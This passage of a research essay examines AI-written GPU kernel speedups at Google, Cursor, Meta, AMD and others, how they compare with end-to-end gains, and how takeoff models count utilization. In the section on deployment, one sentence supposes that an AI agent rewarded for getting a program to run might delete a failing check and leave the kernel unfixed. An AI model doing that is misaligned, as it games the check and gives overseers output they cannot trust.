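AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster, and the steps just before and after it 15% faster, in a model that runs on GPUs. It edited the intermediate code that the XLA compiler generates, which engineers rarely touch, and human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues give no end-to-end figure and don't say whether Google deployed the kernel. If attention took 20% of the running time, the faster kernel would make the whole model about 5% faster.

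Google's best-known deployment of AlphaEvolve concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half of its processors are idle, so that capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job. For each machine, the rule divides the processor capacity and the memory that the job needs by the amounts the machine has free. If these two fractions are c and m, then

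$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. A job that needs half of a machine's free processors and half of its free memory scores −3. On a machine with four times as much free memory, the same job scores about −4.9, because it would use up processors and leave most of the memory stranded.

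Google tested the rule in a simulator before deploying it across its fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for over a year. Google confirmed the gain with measurements after deployment, so the figure is among the better-supported ones in this area. But the rule considers only processors and memory, and the 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing, so the figure is a poor guide to how much accelerator throughput AI can recover.

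### Small gains over mature serving software

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a much larger search with NVIDIA. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes how a planner agent divided 235 kernel problems among many worker agents. The problems came from more than 124 open models. The agents wrote, tested and timed kernels on 27 B200 GPUs for three weeks without human help. If the GPUs were busy throughout, the search averaged about 58 GPU-hours per problem.

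The geometric mean speedup was 1.38x, but the baseline was PyTorch code that a single AI agent had optimized. The new kernels beat it on 149 of the 235 problems and were more than twice as fast on 45. The results against experts' code were mixed. One matrix multiplication kernel reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's library but was up to 9% faster than the library on the small batches typical of decode.

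An attention kernel for prefill did much better, running 1.84 times as fast as the FlashInfer library's version. Lin and colleagues installed it in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving system, and ran Llama 3.1 8B. The time to first token improved by only 3%. They say this operation takes 2 to 5% of prefill time, so by Amdahl's law the new kernel should have saved 0.9 to 2.3% of that time. The measured gain is slightly higher, perhaps because of noise or because attention took a little more than 5% of prefill time in that test.

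In *KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026), the startup Gimlet Labs had its agents rewrite three decode kernels for GPT-OSS 20B on a B200 and compared them with those in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. Depending on the batch size, the new kernels ran at 0.99 to 1.43 times the speed of NVIDIA's. Total throughput rose from 2,602 to 2,657 tokens per second, a gain of 2.12%. Results varied by less than 0.1% over seven runs, so noise does not explain the gain.

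Ordinary users might not see the same gain, because of how the tests were run. Sereda and colleagues fixed the GPU's clock speed and switched off TensorRT-LLM's autotuner, which had chosen different kernels from one run to the next. With the autotuner on, the baseline might have been faster. But the agents also could not work on some of the most time-consuming kernels, including attention, because NVIDIA distributes them only as compiled code. NVIDIA's engineers have the source code, so their agents might achieve a larger gain.

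Databricks, a data and AI company, has published kernel speedups but no end-to-end figure. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin report that their system, Proteus, wrote kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B that ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM. In the one case they describe in detail, a decode kernel for Gated DeltaNet, the largest speedup was 1.6x, on a single input shape.

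Li and colleagues at Databricks also found that many apparent speedups were measurement errors. One candidate kernel looked fast because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Another replayed its launches as a CUDA graph, while the baseline launched each kernel separately. The team concluded that checking kernels had become a bigger bottleneck than writing them.

### Larger gains on less-tuned software

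Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, used the same agent system on image generators and language models. According to Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production*, latency fell by 42.3% (a 1.73x speedup) on the image generator Qwen-Image and by 15.2% (1.18x) on the image generator FLUX.2, both running in SGLang on NVIDIA's B300 chips. Language models such as MiniMax M3 gained at most 5.5% in tokens per second. Baseten attributes the smaller gain to language-model kernels being more mature.

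Some of the problems the agents fixed in the image generators were basic. Qwen-Image processes each step twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and the software was calculating some identical values both times. In FLUX.2, a check in the Python code kept part of the model from using an existing fused kernel. Experts would probably have found such problems long ago in a heavily used language model.

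Baseten's results also show that kernel speedups alone are a poor guide to how much latency will fall. In a final round of tuning, the agents made several FLUX.2 kernels 1.24 to 4.6 times as fast, but latency fell by less than 3%. The same round made Qwen-Image kernels only 1.13 to 1.22 times as fast, yet latency fell by 7.6% in 8-bit and 13.4% in 4-bit arithmetic, presumably because those kernels took up more of the running time.

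AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes the company's agent system, which first profiles a running model, then ranks kernels by their share of GPU time multiplied by their expected speedup.

In AMD's tests on its MI300 and MI355X accelerators, the system raised the serving throughput of five language models by 25 to 108%. In two cases, it moved a matrix multiplication kernel from Triton to another programming framework, and throughput rose by 60 and 96%. For MiniMax M3, it rewrote an attention kernel that had processed text in blocks of 128 tokens, a size poorly suited to AMD's matrix units. Smaller blocks and a simpler method for decoding raised throughput by 42%.

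Baseten gained at most 5.5% on the same model, also in vLLM. It doesn't say which chip it used. If it used an NVIDIA chip, as in its image tests, the difference suggests that vLLM's kernels had much more room for improvement on AMD's hardware. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different agents and settings.

The Gimlet Labs system that gained 2% on NVIDIA's B200 also wrote kernels for Intel's Arc B580, a consumer GPU. Across 37 KernelBench programs, these were 5.13 times as fast (geometric mean) as the better of PyTorch's two modes. Part of the speedup came from lower precision, because the agents' kernels multiplied matrices in 16 bits, while KernelBench's programs use 32.

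A similar contrast appears when agents write an entire serving system. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, built agents that write a serving system for a single model, chip and workload. In six case studies, the generated systems matched vLLM and SGLang on a mainstream setup and were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones.

According to a LinkedIn case study in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, AI-generated kernels and torch.compile together cut the GPU-hours of some internal training jobs by 64.7%, a 2.8x speedup. If those jobs had not used torch.compile before, much of the speedup may have come from this ordinary compiler rather than the AI-generated kernels.

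### Meta's advertising models

Meta has used AI-written kernels more extensively than any other company discussed here. Its advertising service runs more than 1,500 ranking models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. Each type of chip needs its own version of every kernel. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's paper on its system of the same name, new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimize one version of a kernel. KernelEvolve reduces that work to hours.

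The paper reports kernels that run from 1.25 times as fast as PyTorch's, for a retrieval operation, to 17 times as fast, for a normalization step on MTIA, according to the results Clark quotes in *Import AI 439*. As with the benchmarks described earlier, large speedups over plain PyTorch are weak evidence of a gain over expert code.

The end-to-end results are more informative. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a later blog post, reports that inference throughput rose by over 60% for the advertising model Andromeda on NVIDIA GPUs, and training throughput rose by over 25% for another advertising model on MTIA. The baseline for Andromeda already used torch.compile and NVIDIA's libraries, according to sysdesign-wiki, a secondary source.

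KernelEvolve also writes kernels that didn't exist before, which can determine whether Meta can use a chip for a model at all. Speedup figures don't capture this benefit. Meta's ranking models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data, and if an accelerator lacks a kernel for just one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. In one deployment on MTIA, doing so raised the latency of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the limit of 100.

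### Kernel speedups and end-to-end gains compared

The table expresses all gains as speedups, so a 42.3% reduction in latency appears as 1.73. A dash marks results with no directly comparable figure.

| Job | Kernel speedup | End-to-end speedup | Baseline | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini training, TPU | 1.23 | 1.01 | Experts' tiling heuristic | Novikov and colleagues (Google) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, B200 | 0.99–1.43 | 1.02 | TensorRT-LLM, autotuner off | Sereda and colleagues (Gimlet Labs) |
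| Llama 3.1 8B, time to first token, B200 | 1.84 | about 1.03 | SGLang with FlashInfer | Lin and colleagues (Cursor and NVIDIA) |
| MiniMax M3 | – | up to 1.06 | vLLM | Baseten |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, B200 | 1.8–5.2 | – | Best kernels in vLLM | Li and colleagues (Databricks) |
| FLUX.2, B300 | 1.24–4.6 | 1.18 | SGLang | Baseten |
| Qwen-Image, B300 | 1.13–1.22, plus fusion | 1.73 | SGLang | Baseten |
| Five language models, AMD chips | – | 1.25–2.08 | SGLang or vLLM | AMD |
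| Advertising model training, MTIA | – | over 1.25 | – | Meta |
| Andromeda, NVIDIA GPUs | – | over 1.6 | torch.compile and chipmaker's libraries | Meta |

AI-written optimizations have produced end-to-end gains of 1 to 6% for mainstream language models on NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. The gains were larger, at 18 to 108%, for image generators, advertising models and models on other companies' chips. Gains from human-written code vary in a similar way. For example, NVIDIA's fused mixture-of-experts kernels sped up DeepSeek-V3 by 8% and a much smaller model by 93%. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a small training program is an extreme example of how much can be gained when the starting code is slow.

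Andromeda is the main evidence that familiar chips can also offer large gains. It ran on NVIDIA GPUs, with a compiler and well-tuned libraries, yet its throughput rose by more than 60%, so the new code must have cut running time by at least 37.5%. This is probably because the model spent much of its time on operations specific to advertising, which standard libraries cover less well than matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's engineers have had less reason to tune those operations, and Meta's engineers had many other models to maintain.

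This explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, because the large gain is part of the evidence that the code was poorly tuned. A large end-to-end gain over hand-tuned code for a major language model on NVIDIA's chips would be a clearer exception, but the table contains none. Cursor's attention kernel comes closest. It ran 1.84 times as fast as an expert-written library for a particular operation and set of input shapes, which shows that even expert code can leave throughput unused. But the operation took up too little of the total running time for the speedup to matter much.

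### Selective and self-reported results

Nearly every figure in the table comes from a company that built the agent, and several of these companies also sell the agent's services or the chips it optimizes. They have little reason to publish searches that found nothing. Lin and colleagues are a partial exception because they also report the 86 problems on which the agents failed to beat the baseline.

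Comparisons by outsiders can be less favorable. On FastKernels, a benchmark that uses production software as its baseline, the best agent's kernels ran at 0.94 times the baseline's speed overall, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. Developers can keep their existing kernel when a new one is slower, but the result suggests that a typical attempt gains less than the published successes.

The record may also understate what the largest AI developers have achieved. They have the strongest models, the source code of their own training software and enough compute to make small gains worthwhile. They also have a reason to keep those gains secret, since publishing the details would help competitors. Google's 1% is the only figure in the table for training a frontier language model. It covers the effect of one heuristic, written by Gemini 2.0 models that are far weaker than today's. A developer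 that had since optimized dozens of kernels could have gained much more than 1% without disclosing it.

Before-and-after comparisons also don't show what engineers would have achieved without AI. Google's experts would probably have kept improving their tiling heuristic, though more slowly. In another project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Google's ordinary design tools independently found the same improvement.

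## How large the combined gain could be, and how fast it could arrive

The published gains are for single kernels, models or services. To estimate what better code could add to a company's whole stock of chips, one has to weight these gains by the compute that each kind of work uses. Work that takes up a certain share of the chips and becomes faster by some factor needs only share ÷ factor of them afterwards. The total gain is therefore

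$$\text{total} = \frac{1}{\sum \text{share} / \text{factor}}$$

Suppose a developer uses 30% of its compute for large training runs, 40% for inference and 30% for small research experiments, and better code speeds these up by factors of 1.5, 3 and 2. The same work would then need only 20% + 13.3% + 15% = 48.3% of the developer's compute, so it could do about 2.1 times as much. These figures are illustrative, and every input is open to argument.

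### Choosing the factors

The table gives a low, middle and high factor for each kind of work. Utilization covers anything that makes the same job run faster on the same chips at the same precision, including better scheduling. Precision covers the further gain from using fewer bits, after allowing for lost quality.

| Use of compute | Share | Utilization (low / middle / high) | Precision (low / middle / high) |
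|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 30% | 1.1 / 1.5 / 2 | 1 / 1.2 / 1.7 |
| Inference | 40% | 1.3 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 1.25 / 1.8 |
| Small experiments | 30% | 1.2 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 |
| Total, utilization only | | 1.2 / 2.1 / 3.4 | |
| Total, both | | | 1.2 / 2.4 / 5.3 |

For large training runs, the low factor applies to jobs that experts have already tuned, where new kernels bring gains of 1 to 8%. The middle factor would raise a run like Llama 3 from 41% MFU to about 60%. The high factor applies to mixture-of-experts models on new chips. One such model, Beam, ran at 21% MFU.

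The low factor for inference assumes only that faster kernels raise memory-bandwidth utilization from 60% to 80%. The middle factor multiplies that gain by 1.5 for larger batches and by another 1.5 for filling idle hours. The high factor is the earlier sixfold example, which needed four times as many simultaneous users. Such large batches are impossible when customers want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut total output per GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

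The gain for small experiments is the hardest to estimate, because nobody publishes how efficiently they use accelerators. The middle factor is about 2, because METR's agent made plain PyTorch programs about twice as fast. The gain is probably smaller if researchers already use torch.compile. The high factor of 4 assumes that typical research code runs at 10% of peak and that AI systems could bring it to 40%.

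The precision factors for training assume a run that still uses 16 bits. NVIDIA's standard 4-bit software sped up training of one such model by a factor of 1.47, and the best custom version doubled its speed. Making up for a loss gap of 0.4% might take 1.2 times as much compute, so dividing both speedups by 1.2 gives factors of 1.2 and 1.7. A company that already trains in 8 bits on H100s gains nothing. The inference factors come from the Llama 2 70B example with 64 users, where 4-bit weights cut the data read at each step by a factor of 1.8 compared with 16-bit weights and 1.25 compared with 8-bit weights. The middle factor for experiments is 1, because researchers testing a new idea have little reason to add rounding errors that could hide its effect.

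Keeping the two columns separate prevents double counting, a common mistake. Llama 4 Behemoth's 20% of the 8-bit peak implies a possible fivefold speedup, which can't be doubled again for moving to 8 bits because it is already measured against the 8-bit peak. Even with separate columns, multiplying them somewhat overstates the total gain, because communication and memory-bound operations take up a larger share of the time as arithmetic gets faster.

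### How the total moves

The slowest-improving work limits the total, as in Amdahl's law. With the other middle factors unchanged, doubling the inference factor from 3 to 6 raises the total only from 2.1 to 2.4. If inference took no compute, the total would be 2.9. Applying Anthropic's 52-fold speedup to every small experiment would also give about 2.9. A disappointing inference factor of 1.3 would change the total more than doubling the factor would, lowering it to 1.5.

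The shares matter less, provided that no single use dominates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs, so the 30% for large runs may be too high. Reducing it to 10% and giving the difference to experiments raises the total only from 2.1 to 2.2.

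How the gain is split between research and customers depends on demand for inference. If customers want no more inference than before, the company can move the freed chips to research, which then gets 87% of the fleet instead of 60% and produces 2.5 times as much. If cheaper inference attracts enough new use to keep those chips busy, research produces only 1.7 times as much.

The middle factors include gains that human engineers would have found anyway, and METR (2026) warns that reports of AI-found optimizations are hard to generalize from because they are biased towards successes. A combined gain of about 2x therefore seems a reasonable guess for a developer with well-tuned training runs and less-tuned research code. A gain near 5x would require favourable conditions in all three kinds of work.

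### Whether past optimization was worth 20x or 2x

Estimates of past gains differ by a factor of ten, largely because people compare different things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, initially estimated that system optimizations, including quantization, parallelization and FlashAttention, had given a gain of up to 20x. A commenter argued for about 2x, because the MFU of large training runs had varied by less than a factor of two since 2019. The commenter added that FlashAttention speeds up only one part of a model and that many other optimizations help only inference.

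Byrnes then revised his essay. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) separates two comparisons. The first follows a company from year to year. Optimization then only offsets the growing difficulty, and utilization stays flat, as in the MFU record described earlier. The second keeps the chips and the training setup fixed, which makes the gain visible. Byrnes guesses that this gain could reach 20x, starting from a "slapdash" first implementation. He thinks a further 3x might remain many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements.

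The commenter and Byrnes were both describing past gains. The commenter's 2x concerns large training runs on changing hardware, while Byrnes's 20x concerns a fixed setup with a poor starting point. Byrnes's 3x is closer to what AI systems might add to existing code, but it can't apply to a well-run pretraining job at constant precision, because tripling an MFU of 41% would give 123%, more than the chip can do. The 3x is more plausible for inference and research code.

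Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his numbers are impressions rather than measurements. He checks them against one example, OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A program called nanochat now matches its benchmark score for $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that 6x of this could come from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 8x from better data and 2.5x from optimizations. Other splits would fit the total equally well, but 2.5x over seven years is much closer to the commenter's figure than to 20x.

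He also describes how an analyst could count the same gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication lowers utilization from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, so the company has twice the useful compute it started with. If the company reports the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an analyst multiplies that by the doubling in chips, the analyst will wrongly conclude that useful compute tripled.

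### Fu and Dettmers on what is left

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used quantization methods, and Dan Fu, Together AI's head of kernels, disagree about how much more performance is available. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues that GPU performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018. Since then, in his view, chipmakers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as matrix units, faster memory, and 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects further changes to number formats to bring only trade-offs, and improvements at the level of racks and data centres to run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

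Fu replies that developers are far from fully using the chips they have. He cites utilization of about 20% in training and single digits in inference. Together AI summarizes him as concluding that designing software and hardware together could yield another order of magnitude. He also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older and smaller clusters than those now coming into use.

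Dettmers's and Fu's arguments are largely compatible, because Dettmers's main claim is about future chips and Fu's is about unused capacity in present ones. If Dettmers is right about hardware, better software becomes more valuable, because buying new chips would bring smaller gains. They disagree about how much software can still add. Dettmers describes the infrastructure of leading labs as hard engineering around an essentially known design. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he says he left quantization research partly because its returns were diminishing. But he also thinks better serving software could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as the leading labs run theirs, which would be a considerable gain for anyone without millions of users.

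Fu's percentages make the opportunity look larger than it is, because the 20% is a share of the 8-bit peak and memory access is the main limit on decode speed. A tenfold gain from joint design would also require changes to models and chips, so it is weak evidence of what existing accelerators could gain. The same is true of a claim in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, where Patel, who founded that research firm, argues that several twofold gains from optimizing the model, kernels and silicon together can multiply to 100x.

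Measurements made since the debate support Fu on inference. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek V4 after its release and found that output per megawatt on the B200 rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second in six weeks, at the same speed for each user. On the B300, one change to the mixture-of-experts kernels and the division of experts tripled performance in less than a week. Both gains started from software that was new to the model, and part of the gain came from better support for 4-bit weights, so neither can be attributed entirely to better utilization.

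Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Output per unit of rated compute therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8. Software probably contributed, but faster memory and larger racks may have too. The increase makes it unlikely that improvements other than faster arithmetic had already run out.

Some inference setups have even more room for improvement. TileRT, which runs the whole decode phase as one persistent kernel, generated 494 tokens per second for a single user on eight B200s, compared with 136 for the best conventional software at the same precision. That was still only a third of the roughly 1,500 that the chips' memory bandwidth would allow without speculative decoding. But SemiAnalysis also reports a test with longer prompts in which a conventional system on GB300s produced a total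 of 240 tokens per second per GPU, compared with TileRT's 160. TileRT gives one customer a faster answer, which is valuable, but it doesn't increase the fleet's total output.

Fu and Dettmers do agree that AI agents are useful. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu thinks agents have become useful even for writing GPU kernels, and Dettmers tells people to use agents or be left behind.

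### What a doubling is worth in time

A one-time gain can be expressed as the time an existing trend would take to deliver it:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{gain})}{\ln(\text{growth per year})}$$

At 3x a year, a common figure for algorithmic progress, a doubling is worth about 8 months. At 5x a year, a common figure for the growth of training compute, it is worth about 5 months.

The 5x now looks slightly high. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6, so a doubling is worth about 6 months of growth. Company figures are similar or lower. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.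 Its power capacity therefore grew roughly 3x a year, and its compute probably grew faster because newer chips do more per watt.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Byrnes quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, a gain of 2.8x a year, and a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments on the main innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and its survey of other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Byrnes attributes much of the rest to changes that help more at larger scale, such as the move from older recurrent networks to transformers, so some of the apparent algorithmic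 progress depends on growing compute. He puts improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 at only about 30% a year.

Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall by about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. That range is too wide to support a precise conversion, and catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

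| Trend | Growth per year | Time needed for a 2.1-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms alone (Byrnes) | 1.3x | 34 months |
| Algorithmic progress, common figure | 3x | 8 months |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 4.2x | 6 months |
| Training compute, common figure | 5x | 5.5 months |
| Algorithms at 3x and compute at 4.2x together | 12.6x | 3.5 months |
| Catching up with existing capabilities (MIRI) | 20x | 3 months |

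The combined row is the most relevant to overall AI progress. Algorithms and compute improve at the same time, so a company that suddenly gained a factor of 2.1 would reach each later level of effective compute about 3.5 months early. The 8-month figure applies only if the company's compute would otherwise have stayed constant.

The gain would, however, be very fast compared with the past trend in utilization. Epoch AI found that utilization rose by about 1.1x a year among 22 models with published figures, with an interval from no growth to 1.2x. At that rate, the 1.5-fold gain assumed for large training runs would take more than four years.

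### From a finished search to a faster fleet

AI systems can find faster kernels in days or weeks, as AVO and Cursor's agents did. Deploying them can take longer, particularly if the new code could fail without crashing.

After DeepSeek V4 came out, NVIDIA's serving software produced corrupted output at its default settings for over a week. One of its kernels was written for a fixed model width of 4,096, but V4's Pro version has a width of 7,168. A check in the code rejected the larger number, and NVIDIA's engineers removed the check instead of adapting the kernel. Shan and colleagues, who wrote the fix, say its approval took another few days. An AI agent rewarded for getting a program to run could make the same mistake.

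Numerical faults in training can take longer still to appear. The speed optimization made Nemotron 3 Ultra diverge only 40% of the way through the run, so a test of a few hours would probably have missed the problem. Companies can therefore adopt a change that doesn't change the mathematics, such as Google's tiling heuristic, much sooner than one that alters rounding.

Changing a live training run also means stopping it and accepting some risk to weeks of work. The benefit shrinks as the run proceeds. If code that is 1.5 times as fast arrives after half of the steps, the whole run finishes only 1.2 times as fast. If it arrives after 80% of the steps, the run finishes 1.07 times as fast. A cautious team may prefer to wait for the next run, which could be months away.

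New model designs also cause delays. TileRT's engineers have to plan the whole persistent kernel around one model, and a new attention mechanism can invalidate much of that plan. By the time SemiAnalysis published its results for GLM-5.1, that model was a generation old. SemiAnalysis says coding agents speed up tuning within known templates, but new kinds of transformation still need expert judgement. A single large kernel also makes the usual profiler output less useful, which gives an agent less feedback.

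Faster optimization still has some value when the final speed is the same. If a company serves a model for 26 weeks and makes it 1.7 times as fast after one week instead of six, total output rises by about 9%. The benefit is larger for models that companies replace sooner.

### Power limits

A busier chip generally draws more power, but this is not an obstacle if the operator has reserved enough electricity and cooling to run every chip at full load. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures most likely refer to the peak draw of its computing equipment, which would leave room for busier chips. The 1.7x gain on the B200 assumes a fixed allowance of about 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, including data-centre overhead, so it required no extra capacity.

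Faster code raises total output by less where an operator has installed more chips than the site can run at full power. Suppose a site has 10 megawatts for its GPUs and holds 20,000 H100s, because each has been drawing 500 watts on average. If better code pushed them all to their 700-watt maximum, the site could run only about 14,300 at a time, and a 1.5-fold speedup per chip would add just 7% to total output. Lowering the clock speed of every chip would probably lose less output than switching some off, but the site would still get less than the full 1.5-fold gain.

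## How takeoff models count utilization

Takeoff models usually measure AI progress by effective compute, but few have a separate variable for utilization. The rest may omit a utilization gain, count it once or count it twice, depending on how the modeller defined and measured the other variables.

### Where utilization fits in the calculation

With utilization written out, the effective compute that a company gets for its money is

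$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars} \times \frac{\text{rated FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{MFU} \times \frac{\text{effective FLOP}}{\text{FLOP performed}}$$

The last factor is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers measure it by comparing the FLOP needed in different years to train a model to the same loss or benchmark score. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites studies in which this number halves every 9 to 16 months. Faster kernels do the same arithmetic in less time, so they reduce the chip-hours and dollars needed for training but not the FLOP. Progress measured in chip-hours or dollars therefore includes kernel improvements. For example, the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 is measured in dollars, so it reflects utilization and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

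A modeller can combine MFU with the factor before it or the factor after it, as long as it goes in only once. Suppose a company keeps the same chips for a year. Its engineers raise MFU from 40% to 60%, and its researchers halve the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. Effective compute has tripled (1.5 × 2), but a modeller who takes the two inputs from different sources could get three different answers:

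| | Software progress per FLOP (2x) | Software progress per chip-hour (3x) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as rated (1x) | 2x, omits the MFU gain | 3x, correct |
| Compute as performed (1.5x) | 3x, correct | 4.5x, counts the MFU gain twice |

With public data, omission is the easier mistake. Chip counts and specifications give the rated compute, and studies of algorithms mostly count FLOP.

An unreported utilization gain can also look like algorithmic progress. When Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its hardware, it multiplies the chips' peak throughput by the training time and a utilization rate, typically 30 to 50%. If the developer hasn't published the rate, Epoch AI bases it on comparable models from the same period. If the company in the example didn't publish its 60% rate and Epoch AI assumed 40%, the estimate would be a third too low, and the model would seem to have reached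 its quality with less compute than it used.

### What the models do

Epoch AI also splits the growth in training compute into its causes. For leading models, it found that hardware speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. The slight upward trend in utilization would account for about 7% of the growth (interval 0 to 12%), but Epoch AI left it out because the effect was small and the data were poor. Leaving it out is reasonable for explaining the past, but a forecaster who extends the other three trends assumes, perhaps without noticing, that utilization will stay where it is.

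Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (Open Philanthropy, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. In the model, FLOP per dollar rises with hardware research, so a better kernel can't raise it. The kernel would have to count as software. Davidson's definition seems to allow this, since software doubles when algorithms use physical FLOP twice as efficiently. But he based the growth rate of software on measurements of algorithms, which suggested a doubling every one to two years in specific domains, and he cautiously assumed 2.5 years. That figure probably includes little or no gain in utilization.

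*GATE* has the same ambiguity. It has separate variables for hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar, and software efficiency, in effective FLOP per FLOP. Its present-day example is an H100 that costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which works out to 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. But 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the chip's 16-bit peak, and at 40% MFU the result would be 4 × 10¹⁷. Using the peak matters little while MFU stays constant, because it overstates every year's figure by the same factor. If MFU rises, the gain has to be counted as software efficiency or it will be left out of the model. It also fits better there, because software gains in *GATE* improve all the chips already installed, while hardware gains apply only to new ones.

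The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. The model defines effective compute as the stock of compute multiplied by software efficiency. The project estimates effective compute from time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Past utilization gains may therefore already be counted in software efficiency, because a company that got more out of its chips could train more capable models. But the model has no separate limit on how much better utilization can raise software efficiency.

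The scenario AI 2027, which describes very fast AI progress, includes utilization explicitly. Its supplement on computing assumptions, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), uses an MFU of 40% for the leading company's total compute. Other parts of the supplement assume 30% for the company's compute budget, 35% for pretraining, 20% for post-training and 10% for serving customers. The 30% stays the same in every period until the end of 2027, when AI systems in the scenario are speeding up AI research by a factor of 2,000. Such systems seem unlikely to leave 70% of the chips' peak throughput unused if better code could recover part of it.

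Dean's calculation errs in the opposite direction for the AI systems that do this research. In one example, a future chip has 720 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and has to read 16 terabytes for each decoding step. Dean puts the speed at 45 tokens per second for each copy, which assumes that the chip uses all its bandwidth. At the 60% that Agarwal and colleagues measured on two H100s, the speed would be 27 tokens per second. The forecast therefore omits a possible gain in training and assumes that engineers have already achieved the whole gain in decoding.

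Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research, with compute held constant. It counts all progress except additional compute as software. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or improves the AI's abilities by an equally useful amount. A serving system that produces twice as many tokens per chip would count as a doubling. Forethought lists quantization, pruning and better caching as examples of gains in running efficiency.

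Forethought's model includes utilization in its definition of software but makes no explicit allowance for it when estimating the historical rate of progress. Forethought starts with an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI model of a given quality halves every 8 or 9 months. It shortens this to 6 months to allow for improvements after pretraining, then to 3 because better abilities are worth more than extra copies.

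### How much room Forethought sees for better software

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that software gains could reach about 13 orders of magnitude. By their figures, the human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime, and they expect a future GPT-6 to take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one in the brain, matching human learning efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. Improving on human learning could add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17.

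Forethought's later paper uses a similar method and gets 6 to 16. It also lists the possible improvements on human learning:

| Improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain-sized network | 10–100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10x |
| Better data | 3–300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100x |
| Building on differences between people | 3–10x |
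| A better learning algorithm | 3–30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10x |

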